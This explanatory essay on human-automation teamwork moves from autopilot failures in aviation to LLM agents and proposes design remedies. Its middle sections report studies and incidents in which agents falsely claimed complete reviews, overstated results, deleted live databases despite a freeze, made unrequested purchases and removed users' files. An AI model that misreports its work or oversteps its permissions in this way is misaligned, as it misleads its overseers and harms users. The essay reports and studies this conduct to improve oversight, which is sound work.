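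The researchers kept only questions that at least one of an earlier set of models had got wrong, so these error rates are not typical of easy questions. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores on the full set. Each person answered a question only once, so the study doesn't show whether people would have been more consistent than the models. It is good evidence that models have gaps in surprising places, but not that people have fewer.

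### Asking when instructions are unclear

An agent that can't avoid all gaps could still warn its partner about them. Fluent language lets an agent explain its work in plain English and answer questions about it, but fluency can also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the fluency of ChatGPT's answers as a sign of accuracy. To keep a partner informed, an agent also has to ask when instructions are unclear, volunteer bad news, and report its own failures accurately, all early enough to be useful.

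Asking makes a large difference to how many tasks a model passes. Li and colleagues tested two of the weaker models on the 100 tasks under three conditions.

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking questions closed 62% and 52% of the gap between the models' results with only the first request and their results with all the requirements. The agents in the last column had been given all the requirements, so their failures had other causes.

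Even after the client had fully explained requirements missing from the first request, agents got 2.8% to 6.4% of them wrong when questioned afterwards, depending on the model. In Clark and Brennan's terms, these errors were failures of grounding.

The agents also had explicit instructions to ask about critical details, and they asked all their questions before they started to build. But in the real Upwork conversations behind the tasks, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came out later, and a freelancer who had stopped asking questions by then might have missed them.

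*AM-Bench* (2026) found that how often agents asked for clarification varied substantially with the harness, the software that surrounds a model and supplies its tools and standing instructions. It also estimated that clarification would mainly help agents finish tasks and would do little to stop them breaking constraints.

Training can also improve an agent's habit of asking questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to do this, which asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent could score 100% on that measure by questioning every instruction, so the study also measured whether the agent could tell when a question was needed. It decided correctly for about 84% of all instructions, vague and clear.

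*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions. The researchers trained a model to choose questions that were relevant and that the user could answer. The model matched the success rate of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, though both succeeded on only about 37% of tasks. The user was simulated, so it is not yet known how well the method works with busy people.

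### Reporting what was done

Accurate reporting has proved harder. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five kinds of file review, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model could take in all the files for a review at once, and the researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. They then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

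Twelve models produced 1,140 reviews. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The agent disclosed this in only 19.6% of these incomplete reviews. It did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, and in 52.8% it falsely claimed that the review was complete.

The false claims hid missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and reviews that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for reviews that had covered every file. Reviews that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that someone needed to look again.

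The reports that left out a gap resemble Norman's silent autopilot, though a captain who hears nothing from the autopilot may still glance at the wheel. A false claim is worse than silence because it gives people a reason not to check, as when an agent wrongly tells a manager that it has reviewed every file.

The researchers designed the jobs to be demanding and developed them mainly with Claude Opus, so the percentages don't apply to agents' work in general. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. But honesty did vary between models, with Claude Opus 5 admitting the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6 Luna in three of 78.

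Other studies found the same bias. Among the misleading claims classified in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% overstated what the agent had accomplished. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the code to an online repository and reported that the job was done. But it had sent the code to the wrong place, so it had not delivered the change the user wanted. The agent had carried out each step but wrongly concluded that the job was finished.

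*AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents. Nine of the agents' final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The sample is small, but it suggests that agents' claims of completion are less reliable than their admissions of partial completion or failure.

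Owen and Bye found subtler problems in the write-ups from their invention test. When the two agents struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical experiments, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. The agents' working notes show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were. Owen and Bye didn't think the write-ups were directly untrue, and they couldn't tell how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person had to check every result, which took away much of the benefit of using an agent.

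### Speaking up in time

An accurate report is useless if it comes too late. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes, then accurately reported that it had done so without permission. In another case, a coding agent built with the Cursor software deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

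Both cases appear in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 695 public incidents into twelve kinds of failure. Some happen during the work, as when people can't see what the agent is doing or easily stop it. Some happen after an error, such as when no one notices it in time or can undo it. Others develop over weeks or months, as when an agent carries permissions granted for one job into another.

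All twelve kinds occurred whether people took part in each step or the agent worked largely alone, but they took different forms. A chatbot that misunderstands a request may produce a bad answer, which the user can ignore. A journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs found it had bought a dozen with his card. Another user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone.

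Wang and colleagues concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the model. The same model can be safer in a product that makes it pause before deleting anything. But frequent pauses can wear down the person who has to approve each step.

The counts can't be used to calculate failure rates, because they come from incidents that attracted public attention and nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. The collection also counts voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot as "agents". It is useful because it shows that good communication has to fit the speed of the work. The 747's autopilot took more than a minute to run out of control authority after the engine failed, while an agent can do irreversible damage before a person has finished reading its last message.

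### When agents work with one another

Language model agents can easily talk to one another, so they are a good way to test how much a team gains from the kind of talk that Norman valued in human crews.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model.

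A model's ability was a poor guide to how safely a team of its copies would work. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about 5 for the two weakest. But on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

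The researchers tried several ways to close the gap. A group chat for all nine agents helped two models somewhat on the sepsis task, but not reliably. Having agents review one another's code wasn't reliable either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Results were best when the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and named one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file. A safety lead without the specification often helped, but the benefit varied across models.

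The group attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts and were less likely to test the whole program on real data. When they saw a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovering and trying to fix problems accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but less on the news task. The study used only Claude models and took a single agent's choice as its standard, though that choice isn't necessarily right.

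Assigning someone to check work doesn't always stop bad work from being approved. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each team had a planner that read the full requirements, an executor that did the work, and a verifier that approved or rejected the result. Each ran in a separate part of the computer, so none could do another's job. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that had failed an automatic check, they approved it 49% of the time. If missing verdicts count as rejections, the figure is 22%. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished.

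Important details also disappeared between roles. The planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executors' commands and results. The 24% figure understates what got through, because an executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words. Teams scored about 16 points higher than a single agent on the fifth of tasks that the single agent found hardest, but about 7 to 10 points lower on the easier tasks.

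The verifiers in *TeamBench* and the safety leads in *Aligning AI Teams* were both responsible for the final result, but a safety lead could test the whole program and repair it, while a verifier could only judge the evidence it received. That may explain why the leads did better, though the verifier test also used smaller models and different tasks. Kim and colleagues also put people into these roles in 40 sessions. Teams made up only of people spent more effort than the others tracking down missing information, while people paired with agents often slipped into quick approval.

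### Training and product design, or stakes and perception?

Agents may communicate poorly because companies haven't yet trained or designed them to do better. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful without checking whether the work was done. An agent that claims to have finished an easy job has usually done it, but claiming to have finished a long, tedious job takes much less effort than doing it. A grader who sees only the final report may even prefer a false claim of completeness to an honest admission that the work is unfinished.

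The results on clarifying questions fit this explanation, since both training and the surrounding software changed how agents asked them. The safety lead fits it too, since a change in instructions made agents take responsibility for problems they would otherwise have left alone.

However, a problem that training can fix may still persist. After OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company trained a later model, GPT-5, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. OpenAI reported that this reduced false claims. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps the effect of the training did not carry over to a different kind of task, or later training undid it.

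The other explanation is that agents lack the stakes and the view of the situation that human partners share. A first officer can see the same sky as the captain and will be in the same crash. An agent loses nothing if the database disappears, and it knows only what it can learn from its tools and instructions. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, note that people can own an outcome, answer for it and repair a damaged relationship, while AI may not be able to. The 1,534 Microsoft employees they surveyed disagreed about whether AI should own outcomes at all. The survey is evidence of what people expect from AI at work, but it doesn't explain why agents misreport.

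Missing perception explains some failures well. The agents in *SWE-Clar* did much better when given the full requirements, and many of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from misread images. But missing perception can't explain the false claims about file reviews, because those agents had the record of which files they had opened.

The case that stakes matter is also weaker than it looks. First officers have every reason to want a safe landing, but they often fail to challenge a captain. The safety leads did better than ordinary team members although they had no more to lose. Stakes may still affect things these studies didn't test, such as whether an agent keeps checking for problems without being asked.

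An experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers could train an agent with rewards for reports that match its record, then give long jobs of a kind not included in that training to the agent, an ordinary agent, and people working through the same text interface. Some of the people would lose pay if the client later found a hidden fault, and the rest would receive the same pay either way. Half of each group would see only the written request, and the other half would also see the client's earlier conversations and the finished product in use.

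If training is the main problem, the newly trained agent should disclose its gaps on unfamiliar jobs about as reliably as the people with pay at risk, even when it sees only the written request. If having something to lose is essential, that agent should go back to overclaiming, and the people with fixed pay should hide more faults than those who could lose money. If perception is the main problem, both people and agents should communicate poorly from the written request alone and improve a lot once they can see what the client sees.

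## Designing automation to work as part of a team

Norman wanted automation that kept people informed as a good crew member would, but he admitted that nobody knew how to build it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, said designers should build in two properties from the beginning. Observability is how well people can see what automation is doing and will do next, and directability is how easily they can redirect it while it is working. In their view, many systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that don't communicate or cooperate.

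Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, added predictability, which means that partners can rely on a machine's next actions when they plan their own. (This is Matthew Johnson, a roboticist, not the Johnson of the drone training experiment.)

### Checking a system for these properties

A simulator session can test each property. To test observability, an instructor can freeze the flight at a random moment, blank the screens, and ask the pilots what the autopilot is correcting, how hard it is working and whether its effort is rising. To test predictability, the instructor can describe a coming event, such as the autopilot reaching its limit, and have the pilots write down what the autopilot will do before it happens. To test directability, the instructor can ask them to change one thing, such as forbidding use of one fuel tank, without switching off anything else, and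 count the steps and seconds it takes.

The autopilot in the 1987 fuel leak would probably have done badly on observability and directability. Neither pilot had noticed the turning wheel, and they could do little about the correction except switch the autopilot off. *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination* likewise objects that too much automation has only a fully automatic mode and a fully manual one.

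Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide as much of each property as the work requires, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. To determine that amount, they break a job into small tasks and rate each possible performer as able to do the task, able but unreliable, partly able, or unable. They then rate each partner on whether it could provide essential help, make the work more reliable, make it more efficient, or add nothing.

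In the fuel leak, the autopilot could measure the roll very well but could not see the wing, while the second officer could look at it through a cabin window. The table would therefore show that the machine needs a way to request a visual check and the crew needs a way to enter what they saw. Solving one problem can also create another. A guide dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, if a new alert is added, the crew needs a way to acknowledge it.

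Johnson's group used the method in a robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries attempted three simulated disaster tasks. The competition compared whole teams, including their programmers and operators, so the results can't show how much the design method contributed.

### Showing effort and trend

When automation compensates for a problem without telling the crew, a display of its effort is more helpful if it also shows how fast that effort is growing. If a correction uses c percent of control authority and grows by g percentage points a minute, it will reach the limit in (100 − c)/g minutes. With this time on the display, the pilot doesn't have to work out the trend.

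The evidence that summaries of this kind help is encouraging but limited. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), showing robot supervisors high-level indicators of the situation on screen reduced their workload and helped them react faster when they had to change the robot's level of autonomy. The study was exploratory, and its indicators described the situation around a robot, not the effort of a flight controller.

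The main drawback is that the estimate jumps around. If the automation is using 40% of its authority and that share grows by 1 percentage point a minute, it will reach its limit in an hour. If a gust raises the growth to 3 points a minute, even for just one minute, the display will show 20 minutes. Averaging over a longer period steadies the number but delays the warning.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) warn in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that when a machine's advice changes too often or takes too long to understand, the user may ignore it or follow it without understanding it. One way to make advice more stable is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching a message on and off. For example, a message that appears at 20% effort might stay until effort falls below 15%, so that small changes around 20%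 don't make it flicker.

### Alerts that express likelihood

An alarm with one threshold responds the same way to weak and strong evidence. A graded alert notifies the crew quietly when the evidence is weak and more insistently as it gets stronger.

Suppose that 100 flights in a million have a fuel leak, and that the control wheel turns slowly and without explanation on 90% of those flights and 1% of the others. An alarm based on this sign alone would sound on 90 flights with a leak and about 10,000 without one, so it would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Suppose also that a second sign, a falling level in a tank that no engine should be using, appears on 90% of flights with a leak and 0.1% of the others. If the signs are independent, an alarm that requires both would sound on 81 flights with a leak and about ten without one, so it would be right about 89% of the time.

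However, the signs may not be independent. If someone has set a valve wrongly and an engine is drawing fuel from the right wing, the level will fall and the wheel will turn even without a leak. The message should therefore report the readings and leave the cause open. Nolan (2023) gives similar advice to engineers who build tools for running large software services. The tools should summarise, let operators explore the details, and explain every automatic action, but avoid strongly suggesting a cause.

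Crews will probably learn to ignore the quiet notes. The notes would then be useful mainly as a record to check after a stronger alert has made the crew suspicious.

### Early and gradual handover

People often still have to step in when automation is involved in a failure. Nash (2024) examined 189 software incidents involving automation, drawn from a collection of more than 10,000 incidents, and found that people had to intervene in 75% of them. The true share is probably lower, because incidents that automation fixes without human help are less likely to be reported. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) found that unsafe human control actions on highly automated ships were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

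An early handover gives the person time to understand the situation. A gradual one avoids a sudden jump in the controls by mixing the two sets of commands:

command = α × person's command + (1 − α) × machine's command

Here α rises from 0, when the machine has full control, to 1, when the person does.

*SAPS* (2026) describes a simulation test in which fourteen people used several methods of sharing control of a robot with an AI model. One method mixed the person's and the model's commands equally (α = 0.5), and another varied the mix using the cosine, a measure of how closely two directions agree. In a third, the person took over completely when intervening. Workload under each method was scored from 0 to 100 and compared with workload under remote control.

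| Method | Tasks completed | Time for a completed task | Workload against remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 13.3 s | – |
| Remote control by a person | 44.0% | 23.2 s | – |
| Equal mix | 44.0% | 17.8 s | 4.1 higher |
| Full takeover | 65.5% | 21.4 s | 16.8 lower |
| Varied mix | 75.0% | 20.3 s | 17.9 lower |

The equal mix was quick when it worked but succeeded no more often than remote control. Its workload was high, probably because one task required people to keep moving against the robot's own motion, and equal and opposite commands cancel out. In a test with 13 people and a real robot, all three ways of sharing control reduced workload, and full takeover reduced it most. A gradual handover is therefore not always better than switching control all at once.

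The same problem could arise in an aircraft. The captain of China Airlines Flight 006 turned the wheel the wrong way after disconnecting the autopilot, and mixing his command with the autopilot's would have reduced his error. On the Boeing 737 MAX, however, the software was wrong, so mixing would have weakened the pilots' correction. A gradual handover also needs an immediate cut-off for when the person has good reason to think the machine is wrong.

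### Delegating through plays

Directing automation one setting at a time takes too long in an emergency, but handing it the whole job leaves the person with little control. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a solution from team sports, where a coach or player calls a "play" that everyone has practised. In a cockpit, a play called "protect fuel" might hold the heading, keep the valves between tanks closed, and list the nearest airports. The captain could call it with one command and change any step. The crew could also predict the automation more easily because they would already know the play.

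*Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design?* (Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann, 2024) calls automation "adaptable" when the person decides when and how much to delegate, and "adaptive" when the system decides. Plays are a form of adaptable automation, which avoids surprise changes but gives the person one more thing to manage.

*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes a small pilot that used a related method to take apart electric car batteries. People stated a goal in ordinary language, AI models turned it into an ordered list of robot actions, and the robots started only after the person approved the list. The participants carried out 14 goals. Their workload averaged about 15 on a 100-point scale, and the time from goal to action averaged 198 seconds, compared with about 300 for planning by hand. The pilot had no comparison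 group using a different interface, so the results don't establish that delegation caused the low workload.

Approving a list can become a habit, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warned about AI agents. Plays also work only for situations somebody has foreseen. The crew of Qantas Flight 32 declined a fuel-balancing procedure that was much like a play designed for undamaged tanks. A crew needs to be able to remove one step from a play and keep the rest.

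### Leaving some work with people

The 1987 leak is a good argument for Norman's other option, less capable automation. The second officer noticed the falling level in tank 3 because managing the fuel was still his job. A computer that managed the fuel would have freed him for other tasks, and perhaps nobody would have been watching the tank's gauge.

The work has to make people think, and keeping a log may not do that. A pilot could, for example, predict the fuel in each tank before the display shows it. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research on AI advice that supports this approach. People who had to think about a problem on their own before getting the AI's advice over-relied on it less often, but they also liked the tool less.

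Leaving work with people usually leads to more routine errors and a higher workload, which are more serious drawbacks than annoyance. It makes most sense for slow tasks that keep people looking at the readings most likely to reveal a fault, rather than for fast ones such as correcting an aircraft's roll several times a second.

### Testing whether explanations help

A machine can also explain its reasons, and researchers have tested this remedy more thoroughly than most others. They use "transparency" to mean how much a machine reveals about its plans, reasons and predictions.

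*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended a first and a second plan. Its first choice was wrong in three out of every eight missions because of outside information, such as a commander's wishes. Each participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the agent gave only its plans. At the middle level it added its reasons, and at the highest it also stated what it was uncertain about.

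*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that participants accepted good recommendations 87% of the time when they saw the agent's reasons, 11 percentage points more than when they saw only its plans. When they also saw the agent's uncertainty, the rate was 89%, which was not a significant improvement. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

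People need to reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. A person who accepted every recommendation would score 100% on accepting good advice but still be wrong in three missions out of eight. Mercado's group reported that overall performance improved with transparency, which suggests that participants weren't simply agreeing more.

In a later experiment, people did take longer to respond when the agent was more transparent. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used the same three levels of information in a task about defending a base. With more transparency, people performed better and were better at judging when to trust the agent, and they did not report significantly more workload. But a few extra seconds matter far more on a final approach than during a slow fuel leak.

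Other studies found that explanations made little difference or did harm. In one study Bhaskara reviewed, an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. Adding the reason, such as dense fog in the area, improved people's decisions only marginally, and adding the time of the report made no further difference. In other results from the same group, the extra information made performance worse. Bhaskara thought it might have overwhelmed people or created ambiguity. For example, someone who reads an hour-old report of fog has to guess whether the fog is still there.

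Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong advice. Choudhuri and colleagues cite an experiment in which transparency made people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it was correct. A useful explanation therefore gives a pilot something to check, such as a gauge reading, as well as a plausible reason.

### Redesigning the fuel leak

A redesign of the 1987 case, with invented numbers, shows how the remedies might work together. Suppose the right wing loses 100 pounds of fuel a minute, and the autopilot reaches its limit when the wings are 4,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot therefore uses another 2.5% of its control authority each minute, and the crew has 40 minutes before it reaches its limit. All three engines are drawing from tank 2, and the leak is in tank 3.

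The system first has to distinguish a leak from a wrongly set valve. After four minutes, the engines have burned 600 pounds of fuel, but the total on board has fallen by 1,000. A wrongly set valve would change which tank the fuel came from, but it wouldn't explain the missing 400 pounds.

| Minute | Effort | Message | Who receives it | What the crew can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | Tank 3 is down 400 lb. No engine is set to use it. Total fuel is 400 lb short. | Second officer, on the fuel panel with a soft chime | Show the readings; mark as known; forbid fuel transfers |
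| 8 | 20% | Autopilot is holding right wheel. Effort is 20% and rising. Limit in about 30 minutes. | Both pilots, spoken once and left on display | Keep the valves closed; list airports; repeat in five minutes |
| 16 | 40% | Limit in about 25 minutes. Choose a pilot to take the wheel. | Captain | Start the handover; set a time for it; change course first |
| 20 | 50% | Wheel needs half of autopilot's limit to the right. Handover starting. | Pilot who is taking over | Pause; speed up; disconnect at once |

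The first message goes to the person who can check the fuel, so it doesn't interrupt the pilots. If the second officer sees fuel streaming from the wing, he can enter "leak confirmed, right wing". The system then blocks transfers into that wing, recalculates how far the aircraft can fly, and stops repeating the fuel message. If he doesn't respond, the message to the pilots at minute 8 gives them the information that the pilots in 1987 didn't get from the turning wheel.

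At minute 20 the pilot takes hold of the wheel, and the autopilot transfers its correction over ten seconds, at 5% of its authority each second. If it senses no hand on the wheel, it keeps flying and alerts both pilots. The pilot can still disconnect it immediately, as the crew would want to do if its sensors were wrong.

The design would irritate crews with some false messages, because fuel gauges are imprecise and fuel moves around in the tanks. The system could hold back minor messages during takeoff and landing, but it would then report some real faults late.

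The "known" button is risky because a leak may get worse after a crew marks a small imbalance as known. The system should raise the message again if the rate of loss increases sharply, although this will annoy crews who were right the first time.

A faster leak would leave too little time for this sequence. A leak of 2,000 pounds a minute would bring the autopilot to its limit in two minutes, so the system would have to skip the early messages and tell a pilot to take the controls. After an engine burst like the one on Qantas Flight 32, dozens of monitors might produce accurate reports at once. The crew would need a single summary, with details available on request. Someone would have to decide in advance what to leave out of that summary.

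### Teammate or tool

The redesigned system provides information without being asked, operates within limits placed on it, and helps arrange a handover. People disagree about whether to call such a system a teammate.

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and their collaborators think the comparison with human teams reveals requirements that designers would otherwise miss. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do its task without help, and self-directed if people let it act without outside control. A machine that is self-directed but not self-sufficient has too much freedom. Early Mars rovers had the opposite problem. A failure would have been so expensive that NASA engineers managed them in detail. Even when self-sufficiency and self-direction are in balance, people may not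 understand what the machine is doing, and adding more autonomy doesn't solve that.

Bradshaw and colleagues compare a capable machine that works poorly with its crew to a colleague who does excellent work alone but can't coordinate with anyone. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the more intelligent a technology is, the more collaborative skill it needs. An AI agent can surprise its users in far more ways than a heading-hold autopilot can surprise its crew.

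The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the word "teammate" for machines. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), he thinks designers should stop portraying machines as intelligent partners and build "supertools" that people control. He thinks this portrayal blurs responsibility and encourages designers to imitate human social behaviour. He also denies that more automation has to mean less human control. For example, a digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer can change either and decides what picture to take.

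Tong traces the disagreement to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend what people could do.

The two sides use different terms but agree on more than those terms suggest. Like Shneiderman, Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people can be responsible for the consequences. Shneiderman's supertool must show its state and accept detailed commands, which makes it observable and directable. Both sides could accept most of the fuel-leak design.

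The tool and teammate views differ more over initiative. A person normally decides when to use a tool, but a slow, hidden fault requires the machine to alert the crew without being asked. An alarm is a tool that does this, so initiative alone doesn't make a machine a teammate. But a machine that negotiates goals with the captain, as Klein's group wanted, is harder to describe as a tool. The Microsoft employees surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues disagreed about whether AI should take initiative at all, and about whether it should show warmth.

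The most sensible course is to adopt the list of requirements from team research but leave the word "teammate" out of any document that assigns responsibility. A captain who reads that the autopilot is a teammate may expect it to report whatever a first officer would, but it will report only what its designers programmed it to report.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Calling humans and automation a team also implies that they will do better together than either would alone. To test this, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in 2024 that statistically pooled the results of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did another meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. It included almost none of the earlier studies.

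The table gives Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive number means the combination did better.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people in both analyses, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This loss persisted with the newer systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that the 2024 result depended on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone (+0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

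A little algebra shows why. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The person wrongly overrules a fraction *f* of its right answers and corrects a fraction *h* of its wrong ones. The combination is right in

*a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *h*

of cases, which beats the AI alone only if (1 − *a*) × *h* is greater than *a* × *f*. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the person has to correct wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate of spoiling right ones. If it is right 90% of the time, the figure is nine times. As AI improves, people need to be much better at telling its mistakes from its correct answers, and that is where better observability could help.

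Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI brought a larger improvement over people alone when the two divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. These combinations also compared better with the stronger of the two working alone. Explanations were also associated with a larger improvement over people alone. These comparisons are exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

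The 2026 analysis has other limits. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduces the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with an AI model did more than copy its answers. Working alone, they answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and even a fairly weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved their results substantially. The large gap between that model and the stronger GPT-4o narrowed sharply when each worked with people. The final answers also drew on information that only the person had. Both models are now old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to newer ones.

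These results are not a good reason to take pilots out of cockpits. Comparing a human-machine team with whichever of the two performs better alone sets a demanding standard, because researchers learn which is better after the experiment, while a crew in an unforeseen situation has to choose beforehand. The experiments also mostly measure average performance on prepared tasks, whereas Norman was concerned with rare cases for which nobody had prepared.

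### A list of requirements from 2026

Designers of safety-critical equipment work from written requirements, so a remedy may never reach the product unless someone makes it a requirement. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, regulations and research publications. It sorts them into six categories: sharing information, control and coordination, decision support, safety, monitoring the team's performance, and basic capabilities and authority. These divide into 21 narrower groups.

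The researchers then tried the scheme on 448 requirements from 19 other sources, in fields including aviation, health care and defence. They could place 412 (92%) in an existing group. Five specialists also found the categories clear and useful, though they suggested changes.

The list can be used to check the fuel-leak redesign. One requirement is that a system should show its present state and projected future state, and the redesign does this with the effort display and the time to the limit. Another is that a warning of approaching failure should come early enough for people to adjust to the extra work. The redesign gives the crew 20 minutes between the handover and the autopilot's limit, but that number came from a convenient example, not from measurements of crews. The redesign also does not specify who may switch the autopilot back on after the handover, or how the system would detect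 that both pilots were too tired to understand its messages.

Many real specifications have similar gaps. In the second collection, only one of 448 requirements dealt with recovering from a failure, three with starting or restarting the system, and four with overriding it or shutting it down. None required a decision aid to warn its user when a problem was beyond its ability, a warning close to what Norman had asked for. Mavridou and colleagues describe these topics as consistently neglected. But they made up 29 of the 361 requirements in the first collection, or 8%, against less than 2% in the second, so the degree of neglect depends heavily on the documents examined. The number of requirements also does not show how well a specification covers a topic, since one strict rule about failure could help a crew more than twenty about screen layout.
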